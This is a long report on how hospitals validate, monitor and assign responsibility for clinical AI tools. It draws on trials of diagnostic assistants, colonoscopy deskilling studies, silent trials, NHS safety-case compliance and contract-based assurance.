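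Checking also takes time. Suppose a doctor receives 40 AI outputs a day, two of them are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. She would spend two hours a day to find two errors. Few doctors have two hours to spare, and after a week of finding that 38 of 40 outputs were fine each day, most would start to skim.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice, and in some settings this may be more common than accepting incorrect advice. If they ignore a tool entirely, they avoid its errors but also lose any benefit from it.

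In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose complex vignettes with or without GPT-4, and both groups could use conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it gained little from a tool that outscored them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why.

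The Kenyan trial gives similar evidence from real patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 primary care clinics, where 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) worked with or without AI Consult. The tool showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the clinical officers responded to them.

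| The panel's findings | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified | 28.4% |

The advice was usually good, but the clinicians usually followed only some of it or none. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That may be too harsh, because a clinician may know things the record leaves out, such as that a patient can't afford a test. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases.

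Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent use of the advice may have weakened the tool's effect. The trial is therefore a poor test of what would happen if clinicians followed good advice more often.

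Two other trials offer some reassurance about over-reliance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, real patients talked to a chatbot that prepared an assessment for their doctor. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. It probably is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes could also look alike because the assessments matched the doctors' own judgment for most patients, or because the doctors ignored them. The result also doesn't show what doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

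The other trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested the model AMIE with general cardiologists, who reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers concluded that the cardiologists usually spotted the hallucinations, and that cardiologists and model together made fewer errors. This is encouraging, but the 6.5% would leave out any hallucination that fooled the cardiologists. Many of the ones they caught were easy to check, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a scan finding that wasn't in the report.

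A hospital that tells its doctors to be more sceptical of AI may prevent some errors of over-reliance, like those in the mammogram experiment, but cause more errors of under-reliance, like those seen in Kenya. Doctors therefore need a way to tell good advice from bad.

### What helps, and how long it takes

Showing doctors which outputs need closer checking may help them catch errors. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from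 1.4 to 13.9 points.

If a warning light picked out ten of the doctor's 40 daily outputs, including both errors, she could find the errors in half an hour instead of two hours. But the light in this trial was based on the combined ratings of three other language models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the doctor might check even less. A hospital would therefore have to test the light as well as the tool.

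Step-by-step reasoning may help too. In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the single diagnosis and the ranked list brought no clear improvement. The reasoning was about 125 words longer than the plain answer and would take perhaps half a minute more to read. This benefit seems to conflict with Jabbour's result, but Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the answer easier to check. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist specific claims to compare with the scan.

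But part of the benefit may have come from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that it got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI could have made the most difference, so it isn't conclusive.

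Another approach is to make doctors think before they accept an answer, for example by having them record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, such designs can reduce over-reliance but make a tool harder to use. Doctors may resent the extra step and look for ways around it.

Doctors can also check more if the tool lets them explore the data behind a prediction. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. Senior clinicians explored the data more than junior ones and took slightly longer over their cases, often trying to prove the AI wrong. Junior clinicians used the tool more to organise their thinking. Clinicians felt more confident with the tool, but their accuracy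 was about the same with and without it.

AI assistants added little or no time to each consultation in the studies that measured it. Consultations in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer with the AI assistant. That is about one extra minute in a ten-minute appointment, or half an hour a day for a doctor with 30 such appointments. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. But clinicians there could ignore the tool, and often did, so their consultations don't show how long a careful review would take.

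### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

A doctor's review is limited by her own skill, and she may lose some of that skill if the software does the work for her. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

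Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by about a fifth, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

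The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies done without it, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. Their study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. For example, once a centre has AI, doctors may prefer to use it for patients who are more likely to have adenomas. The patients left for ordinary colonoscopy would then have fewer adenomas, and the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients could remain. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

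A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

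| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, though the unadjusted rate was higher. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed throughout.

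This weakens the case that AI erodes skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez describes, AI's benefit came from finding small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less, so small adenomas may be the ones doctors stop looking for. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either.

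Both studies covered one procedure over fairly short periods, so they don't show that a doctor who uses a sepsis score for ten years will forget how to recognise sepsis. But new doctors may never learn to recognise it without the score. Neither study could detect this kind of effect, because all the doctors in them had done colonoscopies without AI first.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Professional bodies generally hold the doctor responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy in 2024 that makes physicians responsible for their use of AI in patient care. This is reasonable because patients need someone to be accountable, and doctors who expect to answer for an error have a reason to look for it.

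But being responsible for an error doesn't make a doctor able to find it. Zhu and colleagues cite a warning that clinicians can become "liability sinks", blamed for AI errors they could neither understand nor prevent.

Negligence law makes the doctor's position more awkward. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by the standard of care, roughly what competent colleagues customarily do. Sánchez describes the present as a transition in which doctors do not yet customarily use AI and are not yet negligent if they don't use it. A doctor may be liable for a wrong diagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

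Once most hospitals use a tool, this standard may favor doctors who follow it. Suppose a sepsis score is low, the doctor waits, and the patient dies. If doctors elsewhere also wait when the score is low, the doctor's lawyer can call them as witnesses. Now suppose the score is high, but she examines the patient and decides it is wrong. If she is mistaken, the patient's lawyer can call the same witnesses against her. In both cases it is legally safer to do what other doctors do, whether or not anyone has tested the score. This supports the view of the doctor in Singapore who thought a widely used program would be easier to defend legally.

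Unlike an informational cascade, this kind of conformity can persist despite good evidence that the score is poor. A doctor who conforms to avoid being sued may keep using a score she knows is poor, because the evidence doesn't remove the legal risk of being the first to stop.

Custom isn't a complete defence, however. Courts in many American states ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done and treat custom as evidence of this. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the court thought reasonable care required it. Such rulings are unusual, but a court could reason similarly about a hospital that relied on a popular score for years without testing it on records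 it already had.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation with reasons other than that the system produced it, and to write those reasons down.

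This is good advice for important decisions. A doctor who writes "score 8%, but confused and breathing fast, so treating for sepsis" shows that she thought about the patient and leaves a record of a possible error in the score. But if doctors had to do this for every output, they would probably start pasting in a standard sentence.

### What hospitals and vendors answer for

A patient can usually sue others besides the doctor. American hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of staff they employ, and can also be liable for failing to take reasonable care themselves, for instance in choosing and maintaining equipment. If a hospital copied another hospital's alert threshold for a sepsis score, and the score missed many more cases as a result, a patient would have a stronger argument against the hospital than against a ward doctor who had no way of knowing about the problem.

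A patient may also be able to sue the vendor for selling a defective product, but American courts have not always agreed that software is a product. The vendor can also argue that it warned the doctor about the tool's limits and left the decision to her. A 2024 European Union directive expressly includes software in the rules on defective products.

FDA clearance gives vendors less legal protection than they might hope. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, partly because that route tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims over devices with full premarket approval. About 96% of authorised AI devices took the 510(k) route, so their makers usually can't rely on *Riegel*.

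A patient would still have to show that the output was wrong and that it caused the harm. That is difficult if the hospital kept no record of what the software displayed, or if the doctor might have made the same decision anyway. Lawsuits are therefore likely to expose conspicuous errors but not a score that is slightly less accurate than everyone thinks.

Assigning responsibility to whoever is able to find the error would be fairer and probably safer. A doctor can reasonably answer for signing an AI-drafted note that contains an invented allergy, because she can ask the patient. If a score misses two-thirds of the hospital's sepsis cases, responsibility would fall to the hospital, which has every patient's records, because a doctor sees only her own patients and can't reasonably be expected to notice.

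## What should be shown before a hospital lets clinicians rely on an AI tool?

Before clinicians rely on an AI tool, the hospital should be able to show that the tool is accurate enough on the hospital's own patients, that it works with live data, and that a named person has thought through how it could cause harm. Methods for showing this already exist, but each supports only some of the assumptions behind inferring from a tool's routine use that it was properly developed and tested.

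| Safeguard | Assumption it supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | The test covered patients like mine | How clinicians will respond to the output |
| Silent trial | The test was sound, because the tool ran on live data | Whether the tool changes care |
| Staged rollout | The test covered the use I make of the tool | Rare harms |
| Safety case and hazard log | Someone tested the tool, and a named person answers for it | That the tests were any good |
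| Outside assurance | The test was sound | Accuracy at this hospital, unless the outsider tested it there |
| Evidence terms in the contract | The result still holds, and someone would tell me if it did not | Anything, if nobody checks the vendor's figures |

### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

Local validation starts with a precise statement of what the tool is for, such as "An alert prompts a nurse to re-examine a ward patient within 30 minutes." A statement like "The score helps with sepsis" is too vague to test. The precise version also makes clear that clinicians should not withhold antibiotics because of a low score.

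The same product can have several uses. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a program that can detect up to 124 findings. It can mark them on the image for a clinician, or work in the background to prioritise X-rays for radiologists to read. Hospitals that use it to prioritise X-rays must decide in advance which findings move an X-ray up the queue, so the program may work quite differently from one hospital to another.

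The hospital then has to define the outcome, and the vendor's labels may be a poor guide. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* tested how well a commercial program identified X-rays that raised an urgent suspicion of lung cancer. Labels that sound relevant, such as "mass", were weak predictors, while the tuberculosis label was unexpectedly strong, so a hospital that chose labels by their names would have chosen poorly.

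Next, the hospital should decide how much error it will accept. It might require the sepsis score to catch at least 75% of cases, with no more than four false alarms for each correct alarm. It should write these limits down before it sees any results, because people who have already paid for a tool can find reasons to accept almost any figure.

The test patients should be recent and consecutive, such as everyone admitted to the wards in the past year. If staff pick clear examples of sepsis and clearly healthy patients, the tool will look better than it is. Staff should also give the tool only what was in the record when it would have made its prediction, not results that arrived later.

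The hospital can then measure sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, for all patients and for subgroups. A single figure for accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024) found in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* that a chest X-ray program used in primary care had an overall accuracy of 95% but a sensitivity of only 48%. The program missed about half of the conditions that were present, but its overall accuracy was high because conditions were usually absent and it was good at recognising that.

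To check calibration, the hospital can group patients by their predicted risk and compare that risk with the share of each group who had sepsis. Some vendors make this impossible. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* examined a chest X-ray program that a hospital was using routinely. The program scored each finding from 1 to 100 and called anything above 50 positive, but the researchers couldn't see scores of 50 or lower, so they couldn't test its calibration or try a different threshold. A hospital should insist on access to every score before it buys a tool.

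An AI scribe needs a different test because it has no score or threshold. Clinicians could compare a random sample of its draft notes with recordings of the visits and count the invented details and omissions. If none of 300 sampled drafts contained an invented medication, the hospital could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 of the scribe's drafts would contain one.

### How many patients the test needs

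The number of patients depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the answer. For sensitivity, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of patients with the condition, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of about 80% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246.

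All 246 patients must have sepsis, because sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags. If 7% of admissions have sepsis, the hospital needs about 3,500 admissions to find 246 cases, and it would need many more for a rarer condition.

| Margin of error | Patients with the condition | Admissions if 7% have it | Admissions if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | about 900 | 3,100 |
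| 5 points | 246 | about 3,500 | 12,300 |
| 3 points | 683 | about 9,800 | about 34,000 |

A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year takes about four months to reach 3,500, while one with 1,500 a year takes more than two years. Either can use stored records instead of waiting, if its patients and its way of recording data haven't changed much since those records were made.

The same 3,500 admissions also give good estimates of the other measures. If the score's specificity were 90%, it would flag about 197 patients with sepsis and 327 without it, so its positive predictive value would be 38%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

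Measuring the score's sensitivity in a subgroup takes many more admissions. If one in ten patients belongs to a particular ethnic group, and sepsis is as common in that group as in others, the hospital would need 35,000 admissions to measure sensitivity in the group to within 5 percentage points. With 3,500 admissions, it would have about 25 sepsis cases from the group and a margin of error of about 16 points, which is enough to detect a severe failure in that group but not a moderate bias.

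### Choosing the threshold: the Singapore X-ray program

A hospital can choose a threshold to suit its own use, as with the chest X-ray program in the Singapore clinic. Sim, Lin and colleagues tested the program on 816 X-rays from two primary care clinics and a large hospital (*How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*, 2026). At the maker's default threshold of 0.15, its sensitivity was 87.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 raised sensitivity to 93.2%, but specificity at that setting was 71.7%.

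The published percentages imply that about half of the X-rays were abnormal and that specificity at the default threshold was about 85%. We can use these estimates to express the trade-off in numbers of X-rays.

| Threshold | Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 52 | about 61 |
| 0.10 | about 28 | about 115 |

The lower threshold catches about 24 more abnormal X-rays and flags about 54 more normal ones, or roughly two extra false alarms for each extra abnormality. That seems sensible for this clinic, because after a false alarm the doctor usually waits for a radiologist to read the X-ray the same day, while a patient whose pneumonia is missed may go home untreated and have to be called back.

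Another team in Singapore made the opposite choice, and neither team's threshold would have suited the other. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a program used to detect pneumonia on X-rays at a national COVID-19 screening facility. To avoid wasting scarce resources on false alarms, the team chose a threshold with 97.1% specificity and 78.8% sensitivity. Among 3,714 X-rays, the program missed about 40 of 189 cases of pneumonia and raised about 100 false alarms.

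The threshold can also greatly change the workload. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, one program flagged 70%, 40% and 18% of outpatients' X-rays at three different thresholds.

Even a careful local study may not predict how a tool performs in the clinic. Kuang and colleagues report that the Singapore program classified 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal over ten weeks of live use. If it was as accurate as in the threshold study, about 64% of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal. That seems high for primary care, where many X-rays show nothing important. If only 30% were abnormal, the program flagged about 60% of the normal ones, which means its specificity was about 40%, compared with 72% in the threshold study.

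Kuang and colleagues don't report how many of the 587 X-rays were actually abnormal, so the true specificity could be anywhere in between. But the way Sim and colleagues chose their X-rays could explain a drop. They selected images to represent the range of findings common in primary care. They also left out images with findings the program doesn't support, such as bone abnormalities and medical devices, whereas a clinic has to run the program on patients with those findings too.

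The program seems to have been useful anyway. CHI's project summary, *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025), reports that doctors reached a decision 12 minutes sooner on average, and almost 22 minutes sooner when the X-ray was normal. If the program flagged fewer normal X-rays, more patients would get the larger time reduction.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live patient data but doesn't show clinicians the output. This can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data, before they affect anyone's care.

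In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. They hoped to spare the others some invasive tests. On images set aside from the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90.

From August to December 2020, researchers recorded the model's predictions for new patients while the clinicians treated them as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model had flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, although only 136 did. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity zero, so it would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the sensitivity.

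The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem was that the team had built the model with JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and needed a second silent trial to test it, because they had used the first trial's data to find the fix. In the second trial, the AUROC was 0.91.

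This fault was in the connection between the model and one hospital's files. A doctor could not have spotted it by looking at the images, and neither an excellent published study nor the model's use at other hospitals would have revealed it.

The second trial also illustrates how little a small subgroup can show. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but only six of the obstructed kidneys in that trial belonged to girls. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 54%.

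Larger silent trials can measure how often a tool makes dangerous mistakes. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program silently on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over a year. The program classified 12,422 of them as normal, and experts found that 31 of its misses were clinically significant.

Storey and colleagues report significant misses in 0.05% of all the X-rays. A hospital that plans to let radiologists read the "normal" X-rays last should instead use the rate among those X-rays, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. That may well be acceptable if a radiologist still reads them eventually, but much less so if nobody does.

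The trial also shows why the answers used to judge an AI tool need checking. Software had sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and 412 of the apparent disagreements turned out to be errors by the sorting software. Without the expert review, the AI program would have looked worse than it was.

Hospitals can use the term "silent trial" to mean very different things. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers describe and report these trials in widely varying ways, and that there is no formal guidance on running them. A doctor whose hospital says it ran a silent trial should ask how many patients in the trial had the condition, and what result would have made the hospital reject the tool.

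### Letting clinicians use it in stages

A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with a tool, or whether patients will benefit. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied software that moved abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue at five NHS trusts. The software did this on randomly chosen days, and the study analysed 93,326 X-rays.

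When AI software reordered the queue, the median wait for a radiology report fell from 47 hours to 34 hours. But patients who had a CT scan waited a median of 53 days for it with or without reordering. Those with lung cancer waited 44 days for their diagnosis with reordering and 46 days without, a difference easily explained by chance. Woznitza and colleagues think reports still didn't arrive fast enough to change what happened next, perhaps because the hospitals had little capacity to arrange scans and appointments sooner. They recommend against using AI to reorder the queue for these patients.

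Accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because the bottleneck was outside the software. Other hospitals could also switch a tool on for randomly chosen days.

A hospital can also limit what clinicians do with a tool at first. In Singapore, the chest X-ray program began with a testing period in which doctors could see its output while radiologists reported as usual. Doctors later began to act on X-rays the program classed as normal, but they could still ask for an early radiologist's report if they were unsure. Another doctor also checked the radiologists' next-day reports so that the clinic could recall patients if necessary.

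Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a similar progression for clinical AI in general. A tool would first only raise alerts, then make recommendations for clinicians to review, and finally take limited actions under supervision. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, and all three authors are affiliated with a company in the field. But the idea is sound if the hospital decides in advance what evidence would justify each step. Otherwise the hospital may move to the next stage just because nothing bad seems to have happened.

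That can be weak evidence. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The Singapore program classed 177 X-rays as normal in the ten weeks that Kuang and colleagues describe. Even if none of them had been a serious miss, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 59. To show that serious misses were rarer than one in 400, the clinic would need about 1,200 "normal" X-rays with no serious misses. At 177 every ten weeks, that would take more than a year.

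### The safety case and the hazard log

Accuracy is only one of the things that can go wrong. The data feed might fail, or nurses might stop responding to alerts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It usually draws on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the organisation has done about it. For the sepsis score, part of the log might look like this:

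| Hazard | Possible cause | Precaution | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score stays low in a patient with sepsis | Staff enter vital signs late | Policy states that a low score never rules out sepsis | Monthly count of sepsis cases without an alert |
| Nurses ignore alerts | Too many false alarms | Change the threshold or limit repeated alerts | Share of alerts answered within 30 minutes |
| An old score stays on the screen | The data feed fails | The screen displays "no score" after an hour without data | Automatic daily test |

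In England, the law requires both the developers of these tools and the organisations that adopt them to assess the risks. Developers must follow a standard called DCB0129, and adopting organisations must follow another, DCB0160, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks developers for a hazard log that records how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored.

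Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that, under the two standards, the developer prepares one safety case that all its customers can use. Each customer must then make its own assessment, because a product that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, must carry out these assessments.

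The division of labour makes sense because a developer can't know that a particular ward enters vital signs three hours late, and a hospital can't inspect the developer's code. If both did their part, a doctor in England who saw a tool in use could reasonably infer that someone had examined its risks.

She would usually be wrong. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 responded. Of the digital tools with compliance data, 17.3% had documented safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had none. The median organisation had both documents for about a quarter of its tools.

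These figures cover digital tools in general, so AI tools may do better or worse. The counts are also rough. Hospital trusts reported between three and 1,115 tools each, which suggests that they understood the question differently. Some organisations may also have assessed a tool and lost the paperwork, though a lost safety case is of little use when something goes wrong.

The same researchers later attributed the low compliance to poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes, and a tendency to treat the safety officer's role as an extra duty, according to an August 2026 press release from BMJ Group. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and Oskrochi and colleagues found that trusts used an average of 107 tools. At about 1,700 working hours a year per full-time officer,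 that allows roughly 20 hours a year per tool, and the real figure is probably lower because many officers have other duties.

NHS England has been reviewing both standards. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Clearer standards would help, but they won't give safety officers more time or make anyone check their work.

Even a complete safety case can rest on poor evidence. For example, a hospital could write "the vendor reports a sensitivity of 80%" beside the first hazard in its log and treat that hazard as resolved. Safety cases are most useful when the person who approves them can reject them and sometimes does.

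### Assurance from outside the hospital

Third-party assurance could save hospitals some of this work. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use, protect their data, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

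The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Such a certificate can show that a hospital has a process for testing its tools, but not that the sepsis score on a particular ward catches most cases of sepsis.

An assurance laboratory tests the tool itself. The coalition has promoted a network of these laboratories, which would evaluate products for hospitals that lack the data or expertise. The Singapore X-ray program had a similar evaluation. In *Evaluating the use of AI in the deployment setting*, the AI testing company Resaro describes how it compared the program with a practising radiologist and recommended thresholds for the clinic. The group that runs the clinic called the work thorough, though its comments appear on Resaro's own website.

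Resaro tested the program for the setting where doctors would use it, which makes the results much more useful to them. A laboratory that tests a product once, on data from a few large hospitals, provides good external validation, but each customer still has to find out whether the result holds locally.

### Writing the evidence into the contract

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a "minimum evidence package" built around three promises:

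1. The tool's predicted risks match what happens to patients.
2. The vendor states which patients the tool is for, and the tool works consistently across groups of them.
3. The tool signals when it is uncertain, especially about patients unlike those it learned from.

For each promise, the vendor supplies evidence and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. They do this every year and whenever the model is updated or the mix of patients changes. If the results are materially worse than when the hospital introduced the tool, the response may range from recalibrating the tool to suspending it. Kelly means this as a professional agreement, not a legal one, but a hospital could put the same terms in its purchase contract.

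The proposal is untested, and a hospital would need to tighten it in two ways. First, the contract needs a minimum standard of accuracy, because a tool that was inaccurate from the start could meet a requirement to stay as accurate as it was. Second, the contract needs to define "materially worse" with a number. If the hospital tests the sepsis score on 246 cases each year and sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, the vendor can fairly say that the drop could be chance. A fall of ten points would usually be clear evidence of a decline. The hospital and vendor should agree in advance what happens if the fall is between five and ten points.

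Kelly's measures also suit predictive models much better than generative ones. For an AI scribe or chatbot, a contract could instead require the vendor to announce every model change and give the hospital time to repeat its own tests.

### Cost, influence and false comfort

The most practical objection is that small hospitals have too few staff and patients to do all this. A hospital with 1,500 admissions a year may have no data scientist, and would take more than two years to collect enough sepsis cases. If it had to complete every step for every tool, it would probably give up on AI or fill in the forms without doing the work, as many NHS organisations may already be doing.

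Hospitals could share the larger tests. Five hospitals of that size, with similar patients and the same record system, would together see 3,500 admissions in less than six months. They could jointly pay for one analyst and one safety officer with enough time for the job. In the American figures, hospitals that belong to a larger system are much more likely to have tested most of their models, which suggests that sharing tests can work.

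Each hospital would still need a small local test, because the same sepsis model has performed very differently at different sites. Twenty local sepsis cases would be enough to reveal a severe drop in sensitivity. If the regional test found a sensitivity of 80%, the hospital should expect the score to detect about 16 of the 20. If it detects only seven, the true local sensitivity is probably below 60%, and the hospital should find out why before switching the score on. A mismatched file format, like the one in Toronto, would be obvious from far fewer patients.

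Regulators can also cut the paperwork. NHS England has removed a quarter of the questions from the assessment it uses when buying digital tools. It says this was mainly to avoid duplicating other checks. A hospital can match its effort to the risk, with the most thorough tests for tools that could lead clinicians to withhold treatment. If it can't test such a tool even with help from nearby hospitals, it has a good reason not to use it.

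Industry influence is harder to deal with because technology companies know a great deal about testing AI, and excluding them from writing the standards would make the standards worse. But they benefit from tests that their own products pass and smaller competitors can't afford. A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income also has a reason not to fail their products. It would help if hospitals or public bodies chose and paid the laboratories, and if the laboratories published every result, including failures. Laboratories that test blood for hospitals already face similar checks, because an outside organisation grades their answers.

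People may treat a certificate as proof that a tool is safe. A doctor who used to assume that someone had checked any score the hospital displayed might now rely on the certificate instead, without knowing any more about the score. A certificate should therefore list the tool's version and intended use, the patients it was tested on, the results and an expiry date. A midwife who reads "version 2, tested on 3,500 adult ward patients, caught 80% of sepsis cases, not tested in maternity" has a good reason not to rely on the score.

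## How can assurance be kept up and made visible once a tool is in use?

A good test shows how a tool performed with the patients, records and software that a hospital had at the time. All of these change, so the result gradually becomes a less reliable guide to how the tool performs now. To keep its assurance current, a hospital has to continue measuring the tool's performance, decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, and tell clinicians what it finds.

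### Why a sound test expires

A model's performance can drift even if nobody alters the model. Besides changes in patients and clinical practice, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in devices, coding systems and how common a disease is as causes. For example, if a score counts an order for a lactate test as a warning sign and doctors start ordering the test for more patients, the score will raise more false alarms.

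COVID-19 changed most of these things at once, and models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from Epic's sepsis model because the change in the hospital's patients was causing false alarms.

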